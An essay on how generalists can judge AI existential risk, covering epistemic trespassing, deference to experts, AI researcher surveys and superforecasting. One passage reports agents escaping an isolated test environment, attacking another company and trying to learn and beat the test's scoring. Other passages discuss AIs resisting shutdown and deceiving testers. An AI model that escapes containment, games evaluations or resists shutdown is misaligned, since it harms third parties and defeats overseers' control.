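# Judging AI risk without expertise in every field it involves

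## Why no single field can answer the question of AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause serious harm, and people disagree most about harm on the largest scale. Many researchers, and some heads of the companies that build AI, say advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe this century. Others think this is very unlikely, or that nobody can tell. The claim covers several scenarios. Someone might use an AI system as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. A system might pursue ends its developers never intended, and resist correction. Or rival governments might hand decisions to machines they do not understand. Writers on the subject call the worst outcomes existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

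Nearly everyone who has to take a position on the claim is a generalist, a person who judges a question that draws on several technical fields without being expert in most of them. To judge it from the evidence up, a generalist would need to know about:

- machine learning: how developers train models, what their tests measure, and whether a model that behaves well in a test will behave well in use;
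- computer security: whether thieves can steal a model or users can strip out its safeguards, and how an automated attacker would fare against defenders with similar tools;
- biology: whether a model's instructions would bring an amateur closer to making a dangerous virus, or whether materials and skill at the bench would still stand in the way;
- economics: how fast firms will build and adopt more capable systems, and whether AI that speeds up AI research would run into diminishing returns;
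- international politics: whether rival states would slow down together, and whether either could check that the other had done so;
- the philosophy of goals and decisions: what it means for a machine to have a goal, and how much weight a small chance of an enormous loss deserves.

Law and military strategy could also be on the list, and the fields' questions cannot be fully separated. What a thief could do with a stolen model depends on what the model can do, so the security engineer needs an answer from the machine-learning researcher first, and perhaps one from the biologist too.

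### Experts, hybridized questions and trespassers

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university discipline. An expert in a field has enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Expertise is relative to a time. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day because he had enough of the evidence and knew how to interpret it, though many of his views were false. Even a flawless expert can go wrong when the evidence is limited, and evidence about AI systems that people may build decades from now is bound to be limited. Ballantyne also distinguishes expertise from the social standing that titles confer. A professor of computer science has that standing but may never have looked at the evidence on whether tests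 for dangerous abilities work.

Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is the cause of the Cretaceous–Paleogene extinction, which ended the age of the dinosaurs. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on it. A question can be hybridized even if experts from only one field address it, so AI risk would still be a hybridized question if only machine-learning researchers debated it.

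AI risk meets the definition in every way that Ballantyne lists. One small part of it is whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The evidence comes partly from records of the chatbot's answers and partly from knowledge of what goes wrong in laboratories. A trial comparing amateurs with and without the chatbot requires a biologist's skill in designing experiments and skill in getting the best out of a model, since a model used badly will look safer than it is. Judging whether the result could be a global catastrophe also requires what epidemiologists know about outbreaks and what security services know about the people who might want to start one.

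The extinction is in one respect easier to judge than AI risk, because it happened and left traces in rock that people from different fields can use to check their accounts. No AI catastrophe has happened, and people who disagree about how likely one is also disagree about which past events it would resemble.

Ballantyne defines epistemic trespassing as passing judgement in a field where one lacks competence, after gaining competence in another. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, but medical researchers ran studies and concluded that the treatment had no such effects. A trespasser may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. An economist might understand the statistics of a safety test but never have seen the results, while a diplomat might have the results but be unable to interpret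 them. Ballantyne argues that people who recognise such a gap in themselves have a reason to lower their confidence, unless they can show that the gap doesn't make their judgement less reliable. He accepts looking into other people's subjects but objects to holding confident opinions about them, and whether an outsider can ever be justified in holding one is disputed.

A professor is in much the same position as a layperson in judging AI risk as a whole. A professor of machine learning may know better than almost anyone how a model learns, but she may know no more than any other careful newspaper reader about whether two nuclear powers would agree to stop training larger models. A virologist can say what it takes to grow a virus but has no special insight into whether a company's safeguards will hold. When either of them gives a probability of catastrophe, a small part of it rests on expertise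 and the rest on a layperson's judgement, and readers can't tell the proportions from the number.

Ballantyne sees two reasonable responses for most people in this position. They can acquire the missing expertise, as the philosopher Al Mele did when scientists announced that free will was an illusion, though Ballantyne thinks few others in that debate have done the same. Or they can limit their confident answers to narrower questions within their own field. The second option is difficult because narrower questions can also span several fields. A metaphysician might stop pronouncing on whether humans are free and say only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, but Ballantyne points out that even this question now involves experiments on people's intuitions and the philosophy of science. Similarly, judging whether an AI model deceives its testers requires both machine learning and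 an account of what deception would be in a thing that may have no beliefs.

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that nobody can become an expert in more than a very few fields, and that scientists depend on trust even within their own. A biologist lets the theory of evolution guide her work without being an expert in it, and one co-author of a paper typically cannot replicate another's part of the work. On this account, generalists rely on other people more than specialists do, but both must rely on them. This leaves open which people deserve that trust.

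### Why wide mastery has become rarer

Nobody has ever mastered every field, but broad knowledge does seem to have become harder to acquire. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) starts from the fact that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. Each generation has to learn enough to reach it before adding anything new, and if knowledge accumulates, that learning takes longer. Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying for longer or by specializing more narrowly, and those who specialize more narrowly need colleagues.

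Jones looked for these responses in about 2.1 million United States patents from 1975 to 1999. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, though he found birth dates for only about 56,000 of 224,000 inventors, using a public website, and warns that this group is not a random sample. The chance that a solo inventor would switch technical fields between consecutive patents fell by about 6% per decade, which Jones reads as growing specialisation. The average number of inventors per patent rose 35%, from 1.73 to 2.33, and teams grew in all 36 technical categories. Patents that built, directly or indirectly, on more earlier patents also tended to have bigger teams, and their solo inventors switched fields less.

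The combination is more telling than any of the trends alone. If people merely studied for longer, one would expect them to know more widely. That they study for longer and also range less is hard to explain unless the frontier has moved away from them. Jones's model makes the point with a little algebra. Let *D* be the amount of knowledge underlying some area of technology, and *b* the share of it that one person learns. Learning that share costs (*bD*)^ε, where ε is a positive number that sets how steeply the cost climbs. When productivity grows at a rate *g*, spending on each innovator's education in the model grows at *g* too, while *D* grows at δ*g*, where δ measures how much extra knowledge each advance leaves for successors to learn. The share *b* then changes at the rate

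(1/ε − δ)*g*,

which is negative whenever δ is greater than 1/ε. Each generation learns more than the last and still commands a smaller part of the whole. A team must cover the whole area between them, so it needs 1/*b* members, rounded up. If each person knows 40% of the area, that makes three.

It is less certain how far this applies to judging AI risk. The patent data end in 1999, and Jones grants that each piece of evidence has other possible explanations and that a scientific revolution could lighten the burden by simplifying what people have to learn. Levy concedes that deciding between two experts' answers arguably takes less expertise than working out an answer from nothing. A generalist might therefore need less expertise in each field than an inventor does, but she needs it in at least six fields, and what she learned about machine learning last year may already be out of date.

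More study might not be enough. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), the philosopher Elijah Millgram describes human beings as serial hyperspecializers, who master one narrow niche and can later move to another. Each niche has its own vocabulary and, he argues, its own standards for a good argument. *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* (Nguyen, 2018) explains what Millgram thinks this means for practical decisions. Someone choosing the shielding for a nuclear reactor relies on premises from particle physics, inferences that chemists perform, and a conclusion in nuclear engineering, and no one person has command of every step. Anyone who delegates a step has to trust what Millgram calls a "logical alien", a specialist who reasons by rules they might reject. Every argument also has possible defeaters, facts that would overturn it, and these become harder to notice as the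 argument crosses more fields.

A fact that would undermine a conclusion can get lost between fields. Suppose a machine-learning researcher reports that a model has passed a virology test. A security analyst takes this to mean that the model can coach an amateur through making a virus, and an official turns the analyst's memo into a probability. The test, however, was multiple choice. The researcher knows this and may not see why it matters. A virologist would see that picking the right answer from a list doesn't show an ability to rescue a failed experiment, but no virologist reads the test. Nobody in the chain has made a mistake by the standards of their own field. The opposite error is also possible, because a model could do badly on an exam and still be good at patiently helping someone.

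*Are you Serious?* (Millgram 2018), a reply to critics, gives an example of clashing standards within academia. An argument that a philosopher finds elegant and compelling can look circuitous and fragile to a historian, whose own decisive case can look to the philosopher like a pile of evidence. Some of the disagreement over AI risk is similar. Those who fear catastrophe often argue by a chain of conditionals (if a system is capable enough, and if its goals are wrong, then…), and sceptics reply by asking for a body of evidence.

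The philosopher Heather Douglas (2018) argues in *Resisting the great endarkenment* that Millgram's picture is too stark. She suspects that few people, and especially few academics, change specialism as he describes, though she agrees that hyperspecialisation is real and enough of a problem without such changes. She would require experts to explain their judgements to outsiders, above all in subjects such as climate science, where success takes too long to show. Millgram doubts that explanation can certify quality. When he presents a philosophical argument to a bright class, the students keep raising objections until he moves on, and it takes a lot of experience to know which ones are serious. On AI risk, Millgram's doubt seems the stronger point, because someone who has heard a clear explanation from each side knows more than before but may still be unable to tell which objection is fatal.

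Schliesser (2023), in *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I*, applies Millgram's argument to AI. He argues that society's official generalists, such as journalists, civil servants and legal professionals, already seem to struggle with specialist matters under time pressure, and that machines whose inner workings nobody can follow make this worse. He suggests that society is more likely to break down on its own than to be taken over by artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most intellectual work), and that such AIs would have as much trouble coordinating as humans do. But he gives no evidence that AI systems would divide into specialists that cannot understand one another, and developers can train a single model on texts from every field. He is more convincing when he says that fields are less isolated from one another than Millgram claims,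 because specialists share general tools such as Bayesian reasoning and game theory, and neighbouring fields develop simplified common languages.

Whether the barriers between fields are low or high, generalists still have to vote, advise and legislate, and there are five main views of how they should do it. One is that they should find the right experts and defer to them. Another is that they should trust superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments, over specialists. Some philosophers and scientists think that an outsider can check the argument directly. Others would divide the question, give each part to the people who know it, and combine their answers. And some hold that probabilities for an event like this are too poorly founded to guide policy. The five camps differ partly over values and partly over factual questions that evidence can help answer: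 who has forecast AI well so far, whether errors cancel or accumulate when people combine separate judgements, and whether AI systems can themselves supply the expertise that a generalist lacks.

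## The view that an outsider should find the right experts and defer to them

Deference means adopting someone else's judgement because of who they are, without assessing their evidence. Patients defer when they take a tablet on a doctor's word, and few people would call them careless for not having read the trials. People who favour deference on AI risk think a generalist should likewise find out who knows most about the question and adopt their view.

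### The case for deference

The philosopher John Hardwig argued before Levy, in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), that scientists depend on trust even within their own fields. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out or checked the whole experiment. If knowing a result required having all the evidence for it, nobody would know that paper's result, including the people who published it. Hardwig thought it more plausible that people can know things by trusting others who have the evidence, and that most knowledge rests on such trust.

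Hardwig's argument makes judging AI risk for oneself much less appealing. An outsider who refuses to defer still has to accept the results of safety tests and virology trials from the people who ran them, and then adds her own inexpert reasoning, which is probably the weakest part of her judgment.

The physician Gregory Lewis goes further in his essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). He distinguishes the view someone reaches through her own reasoning from what she should believe all things considered. For the second, he thinks she should take the weighted opinion of everyone at least as well placed to judge as she is, counting her own view as one among them, with no extra weight for being hers. Suppose she reads a brilliant essay and her estimate of catastrophe jumps from 5% to 60%. Many specialists will have read the same essay, or met the same argument years ago, without changing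 their estimates. Unless she can explain what they missed, their reaction is better evidence about the essay than hers. Lewis still wants people to form their own views and share them, because a group in which everyone only defers has no judgements to pool.

Neither argument requires the experts to be good at predicting catastrophes, only better than the outsider, who may be very bad at it. The harder problem is that the experts disagree, so an outsider who wants to defer has to choose which of them to defer to. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, who thinks it is effectively zero.

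### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

According to Levy, Hardwig accepted that a layperson can gain knowledge from an expert but thought she could have no good reasons of her own to trust that expert over a rival. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, found this too bleak. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) he described five kinds of evidence that a novice can use without settling the disputed question herself: how the experts perform in argument, whether other experts agree with them, how people qualified to judge their expertise rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

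Performance in argument means how well each side answers the other's points. Anyone can watch Yampolskiy's allies and LeCun's debate online, but some of the most quoted expert opinions on AI risk come with no argument to judge. The Prindle Institute's *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse* gives the example of Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, who said in 2023 that there was maybe a 50/50 chance of catastrophe shortly after AI reached human level, without explaining how he arrived at that number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano has written at length about how AI might go wrong, but people tend to repeat the figure without those arguments, and an outsider who sees only the figure can't apply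 Goldman's test to it.

Goldman warns that agreement among experts adds evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Suppose an outsider starts with a 10% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9, and an expert tells her that it will. How far she should move depends on the likelihood ratio of the testimony, meaning how much more probable it is that the expert would say this if it were true than if it were false. If the ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability 25%. Two more experts who reached the same view independently would each multiply the odds by 3 again. But if they would have repeated whatever the first expert said, their agreement is just as likely when the first expert is wrong as when she is right, so their testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 25%.

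| What the outsider hears | Combined ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One expert | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Three experts, two of whom repeat the first | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Three experts, two of whom partly rely on the first | 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 | 6.75 to 9 | 43% |
| Three independent experts | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 27 to 9 | 75% |

Most real cases resemble the fourth row. An expert who checks a colleague's reasoning and would have objected to a mistake adds some evidence by agreeing, but less than if he had reached the same conclusion independently. The values of 1.5 are illustrative. Nobody knows the right values for AI researchers, but there are reasons to think they are low. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that Geoffrey Hinton trained many of the scientists at the centre of the AI boom, and that one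 book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, had a huge influence on elite opinion about existential risk. In 2023 many prominent researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warnings as those of "scientists and experts". The signatures don't show how many of these researchers had worked through the question before being asked to sign.

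*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is an extreme case. It reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered a survey question about extinction. Developers train such models on much the same text, including other people's estimates of the risk, so it would be a mistake to count the answers as 241 independent opinions.

Goldman's third kind of evidence comes from people who can appraise experts, most familiarly through credentials and prizes. These are little help to an outsider deciding whom to trust on AI risk. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio say that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation and LeCun disagrees. The prize was also for research in only one of the fields involved.

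Interests and biases are easy to find on every side of this debate. Track record would be the best evidence if there were enough of it. A layperson who can't calculate when the next eclipse will come can still see whether the astronomer was right. No one can check a prediction of extinction that way and then act on the result. An outsider can look at experts' shorter-term forecasts about AI instead, but someone who is good at predicting next year's AI test scores may be no better than anyone else at predicting a catastrophe.

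### Levy's objection and what Goldman could reply

Levy agrees that these are the right signs of a reliable expert, but he objects that reading them in a live dispute takes expertise. How much scientists should rely on each other's work varies between fields and even subfields, so telling a healthy consensus from groupthink takes detailed knowledge of the field. Climate sceptics allege groupthink, and a layperson who takes the accusation seriously has no easy way to test it. Performance in argument is an even less reliable sign, because a well-prepared shill can outperform a real expert who debates badly, and anyone can now have an AI system draft the rebuttals.

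Even experts' track records are open to dispute. Levy mentions one estimate that the 2008 recession led to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, and other evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. He asks how a novice can tell whose prediction came true if specialists can't agree about what happened.

AI risk had a similar case in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that outside investigators found about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to beat it. People who had long warned that capable systems would pursue goals nobody gave them can claim they were right. A sceptic can answer that the agents were chasing a test score, as their training had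 taught them to, and that the test environment was not fully isolated. An outsider has to decide what the prediction meant before judging whether it came true, and its meaning is a large part of the dispute.

Levy concludes that a novice who uses the criteria to pick a winner is doing something very like epistemic trespassing, and has the same reason to distrust the result. He thinks people actually use the criteria to extend trust they already have. A reader who trusts universities trusts the professors they employ, while a reader who checks credentials just as carefully but trusts a sceptical news channel trusts the experts it invites. Levy therefore advises individuals to trust well, which he admits may not be very useful advice. His main hope is for institutions. When trade outgrew personal reputation, trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules gave people other grounds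 for trusting strangers, and Levy wants equivalents for claims to knowledge. A government could reasonably take on that project, but it would not help someone who has to vote next month.

Levy grants that extending trust adds some value, and that patterns of training and citation can separate experts from cranks, although not from sophisticated imitators. A defender of Goldman could reply that the best-known people on both sides of the AI debate are not imitators, so the failure to catch imitators matters less here than in the climate case. Levy could answer that honest disputes are no easier, since the novice must then resolve what the experts could not. But the novice can form an estimate without resolving the dispute. If one camp says 1% and the other 25%, giving the sceptics three times the weight of the worried yields 7%, and reversing the weights yields 19%. Either way she avoids both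 zero and 99%, and some of the facts she needs for the weighting, such as who signed the same letter and who owns shares in which companies, take no knowledge of machine learning. Levy's argument does seem to rule out a confident verdict that one camp is right, but it doesn't show that the outsider would do better by ignoring evidence about the experts.

### What AI researchers know about AI risk

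By Ballantyne's standard, nobody is an expert on AI risk as a whole. In practice, journalists and officials turn to machine-learning researchers, who understand the technology but don't necessarily know the arguments about its dangers. Field tried to measure how well they know those arguments. He surveyed 111 people with graduate-level training or professional experience in machine learning, and asked how well they knew various terms from their own subject and from AI safety.

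One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes would both do better if they stayed on and had more money and computing power, so both would have a reason to resist being switched off. Much of the argument that AI could be dangerous without anyone intending it depends on this idea. Only 21% of Field's respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract says that 21% "had heard of" it, which understates his results.) Still, 78% (77% in the body of the paper) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

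People who knew the safety terms were less dismissive of AI risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting it. If so, an outsider should give less weight to sceptics who haven't read it.

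That reading goes beyond the data. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are the most likely to learn the vocabulary. Field's experiment is some evidence for this. He randomly gave respondents one of four short readings, three warnings about the future and one ordinary news article, and found no clear difference in how much their opinions changed. However, a few pages may be too little to change a professional's mind. People can also hold the idea without knowing its name, and 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

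The sample is also weak. Field emailed 1,090 people, about a tenth replied, and only 87 reached the last third of the survey. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, ten people at most, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The comparisons between groups are much less reliable than the finding that many machine-learning researchers don't know the safety literature. That finding is probably sound, because only a very odd sample would produce it by accident.

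### The AI Impacts surveys

The numbers that journalists quote most often come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The group collected answers for the 2024 survey in December of that year and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

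One question was about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled this question with two variants, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The researchers disagreed about what to do. When asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the present one and 34% chose a slower one.

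Some of the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The surveys define high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and in 2024 respondents gave it an even chance of arriving by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they said 2098. The two events sound almost the same, and nobody has fully explained the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was more than 69 years in the 2023 survey. The forecasts also shift from one survey to the next. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

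The estimates of extinction look steadier. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader, Katja Grace, says that four differently worded questions about extinction or something like it produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. But all four questions were similar in style, and a bigger change of format might matter more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a forum post, claims that different wording in a 2023 survey by that institute changed people's estimates of existential risk by a factor of 750,000. If wording affected AI researchers' estimates even a thousandth as much, a median of 5% or 10% would mean very little. The definition of a catastrophe also matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated risks over three rounds, counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as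 a catastrophe.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected researchers' criticisms of the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction, and some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

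The 2023 survey had a response rate of only 15%, so the people who answered may have been mostly those who were already worried. The 51% who gave at least 10% come to about 760 people, under 4% of those AI Impacts contacted. Grace has good answers to the concern about who responded. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, AI Impacts paid people to respond, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%, which is hard to attribute to people with a passion for the subject.

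But this defence weakens the case for deferring to the survey, because it shows that the median doesn't depend on people who have thought hard about the question. On the survey's scale, "very little" meant that a respondent couldn't remember thinking about it at all. If the median is the same whether or not people have considered the matter, it looks like a common first guess, whereas Lewis's argument for deference relied on experts having already weighed the considerations that an outsider would find striking. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. Her main claim for them is that they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they do. But they don't show that existential risk is researchers' main worry. Portfolio reports that when a different study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only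 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

### Selection and incentives

An outsider who defers only to people who have studied AI risk closely will probably hear mostly from those who take it seriously, since people rarely make a career of studying a danger they think is imaginary. In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The safety researchers may be more worried because they know something the others don't, or they may have been worried before they began studying the risk.

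Self-selection can produce very high estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of about 50% among people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard, surveyed before they heard it. The question was adapted from one that AI researchers had answered two years earlier with a median of 5%. The wording differed slightly, but the paper says that who chose to attend probably explains part of the gap.

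Selection also works in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of the field may include too many people who expect rapid progress, because those who doubt that AI will amount to much are less likely to go into it. That could raise estimates of both danger and benefit. People who think the technology is too dangerous to build may also stay out of the field or leave it. The AI Impacts figures leave out some of the people with the best view of the newest systems, because researchers at the leading companies publish less and less in the venues from which the group draws its sample.

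Financial interests also make it harder to choose which experts to trust, because an outsider who knows only that someone has a stake can't tell in which direction to correct. Companies that profit from AI have a motive to play down its dangers, since fear might bring regulation, but they may also gain from talk of danger, which makes their product sound powerful. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some chief executives of stirring up fear to obtain rules that would protect them from new competitors. Andreessen also invests in AI companies, so his accusation calls for the same caution as their warnings.

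Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more useful. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that both companies were recklessly racing to build systems they couldn't fully control. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. That is awkward for an employee to say in public, although his speciality would matter less if the danger were small. In one of the twelve interviews that SMARTmania describes, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. The nonprofit that made the interviews found its subjects through its own contacts and concedes that they are not a representative group.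 Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believes what he says, and it makes self-interest a poor explanation of his view. It doesn't show that he is right, because people can give up a great deal for a mistaken belief.

Fisher and Severini raise a different doubt about deferring to AI researchers, arguing that the disagreement over whether AI will transform society is mostly not technical. People disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating or levels off. Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists differ in temperament, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". Researchers also disagree about how advanced AI already is. In a small online poll in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of 103 AI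 researchers said that artificial general intelligence already exists, while 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

Fisher and Severini would therefore include more kinds of experts. A historian of technology, for example, might know how earlier predictions of sweeping change turned out. But including more kinds of experts would make Goldman's problem harder, because an outsider would then have to decide how much a historian's doubts should count against an engineer's confidence, and she can't learn that from either profession.

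## The view that tested forecasters judge better than specialists

An outsider who can't tell from their professions whether to trust the historian or the engineer could have many people forecast many events, then trust whoever turned out most accurate. People who hold this view would ask superforecasters about AI risk before asking specialists. The idea grew out of research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began by measuring how well experts predict events in politics and economics.

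### Tetlock's study of political experts

Tetlock published the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the book, that most questions offered three outcomes. For example, a government might lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election. Experts divided ten points among the three outcomes according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities matched how often the events happened, and for discrimination, which is how well experts gave high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't.

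*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than every group of people. Experts also struggled to predict better in their own fields than people from other fields did.

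Some readers took this as proof that expertise is worthless. The British politician Michael Gove cited the book during the Brexit campaign, when most experts were on the other side. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects that reading and says the study never showed that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The experts comfortably outperformed a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The experts also had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and offered no prize for winning.

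The better experts differed from the worse in how they thought. Tetlock described the difference with two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs have one big theory, apply it everywhere and are very confident in it. Foxes draw on many smaller ideas and often say "however". Foxes beat random guessing by a modest margin, while hedgehogs did worse than chance. Foxes also changed their minds more when events went against them, by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If the right response was to drop from 80% to 30%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 50% and a typical hedgehog at about 70%. The AI debate has hedgehogs on both sides. Some predict catastrophe from instrumental convergence alone, and others dismiss it because earlier excitement about AI came to nothing.

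### The Brier score and the price of overconfidence

Tetlock said in an interview that when his experts were 90% sure of something, it happened only about 70% of the time (Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, penalizes such overconfidence. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't.

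An expert who says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time therefore averages

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25,

which is exactly what she would score by saying 50% every time. Had she said 70%, her average would have been 0.21. She does know something about these events, but her overconfidence cancels the whole benefit. Because people get the best average score by stating the probability they really believe, the Brier score rewards neither bluffing nor hedging.

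### What the Good Judgment Project added

Tetlock next studied how well forecasters could do at their best. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a tournament between five university-based teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years. More than 2,000 volunteers, all with degrees, answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise their answers until the question closed. The project randomly assigned most of them to work alone or in teams, and with or without training, to measure the effect of each arrangement.

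*Forecasting Tournaments* gives the results:

- recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of the lead over rival teams;
- training in probability improved accuracy by about 10% over no training;
- working in teams or prediction markets improved it by roughly 10% over working alone;
- better statistical methods of combining forecasts improved it by a further 35% over a plain average.

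These gains have different baselines, so they can't be added together. The project's best method beat the average of untrained people working alone by 60%. The effect of training is the most surprising, because the training took about 45 minutes and people still benefited months later. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that it improved scores by 6 to 11% in all four years of the tournament.

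The project chose its superforecasters solely by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and included over 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). It took the top 2% (60 people after the first year) and put them in five teams of 12. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next, which suggests that luck played some part in their rankings, but not a large one.

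The table shows average scores in the second year on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The project used an older version of the Brier score that also counts the error in the probability given to the event not happening. This doubles scores on yes-or-no questions, so always saying 50% gives a score of 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
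| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

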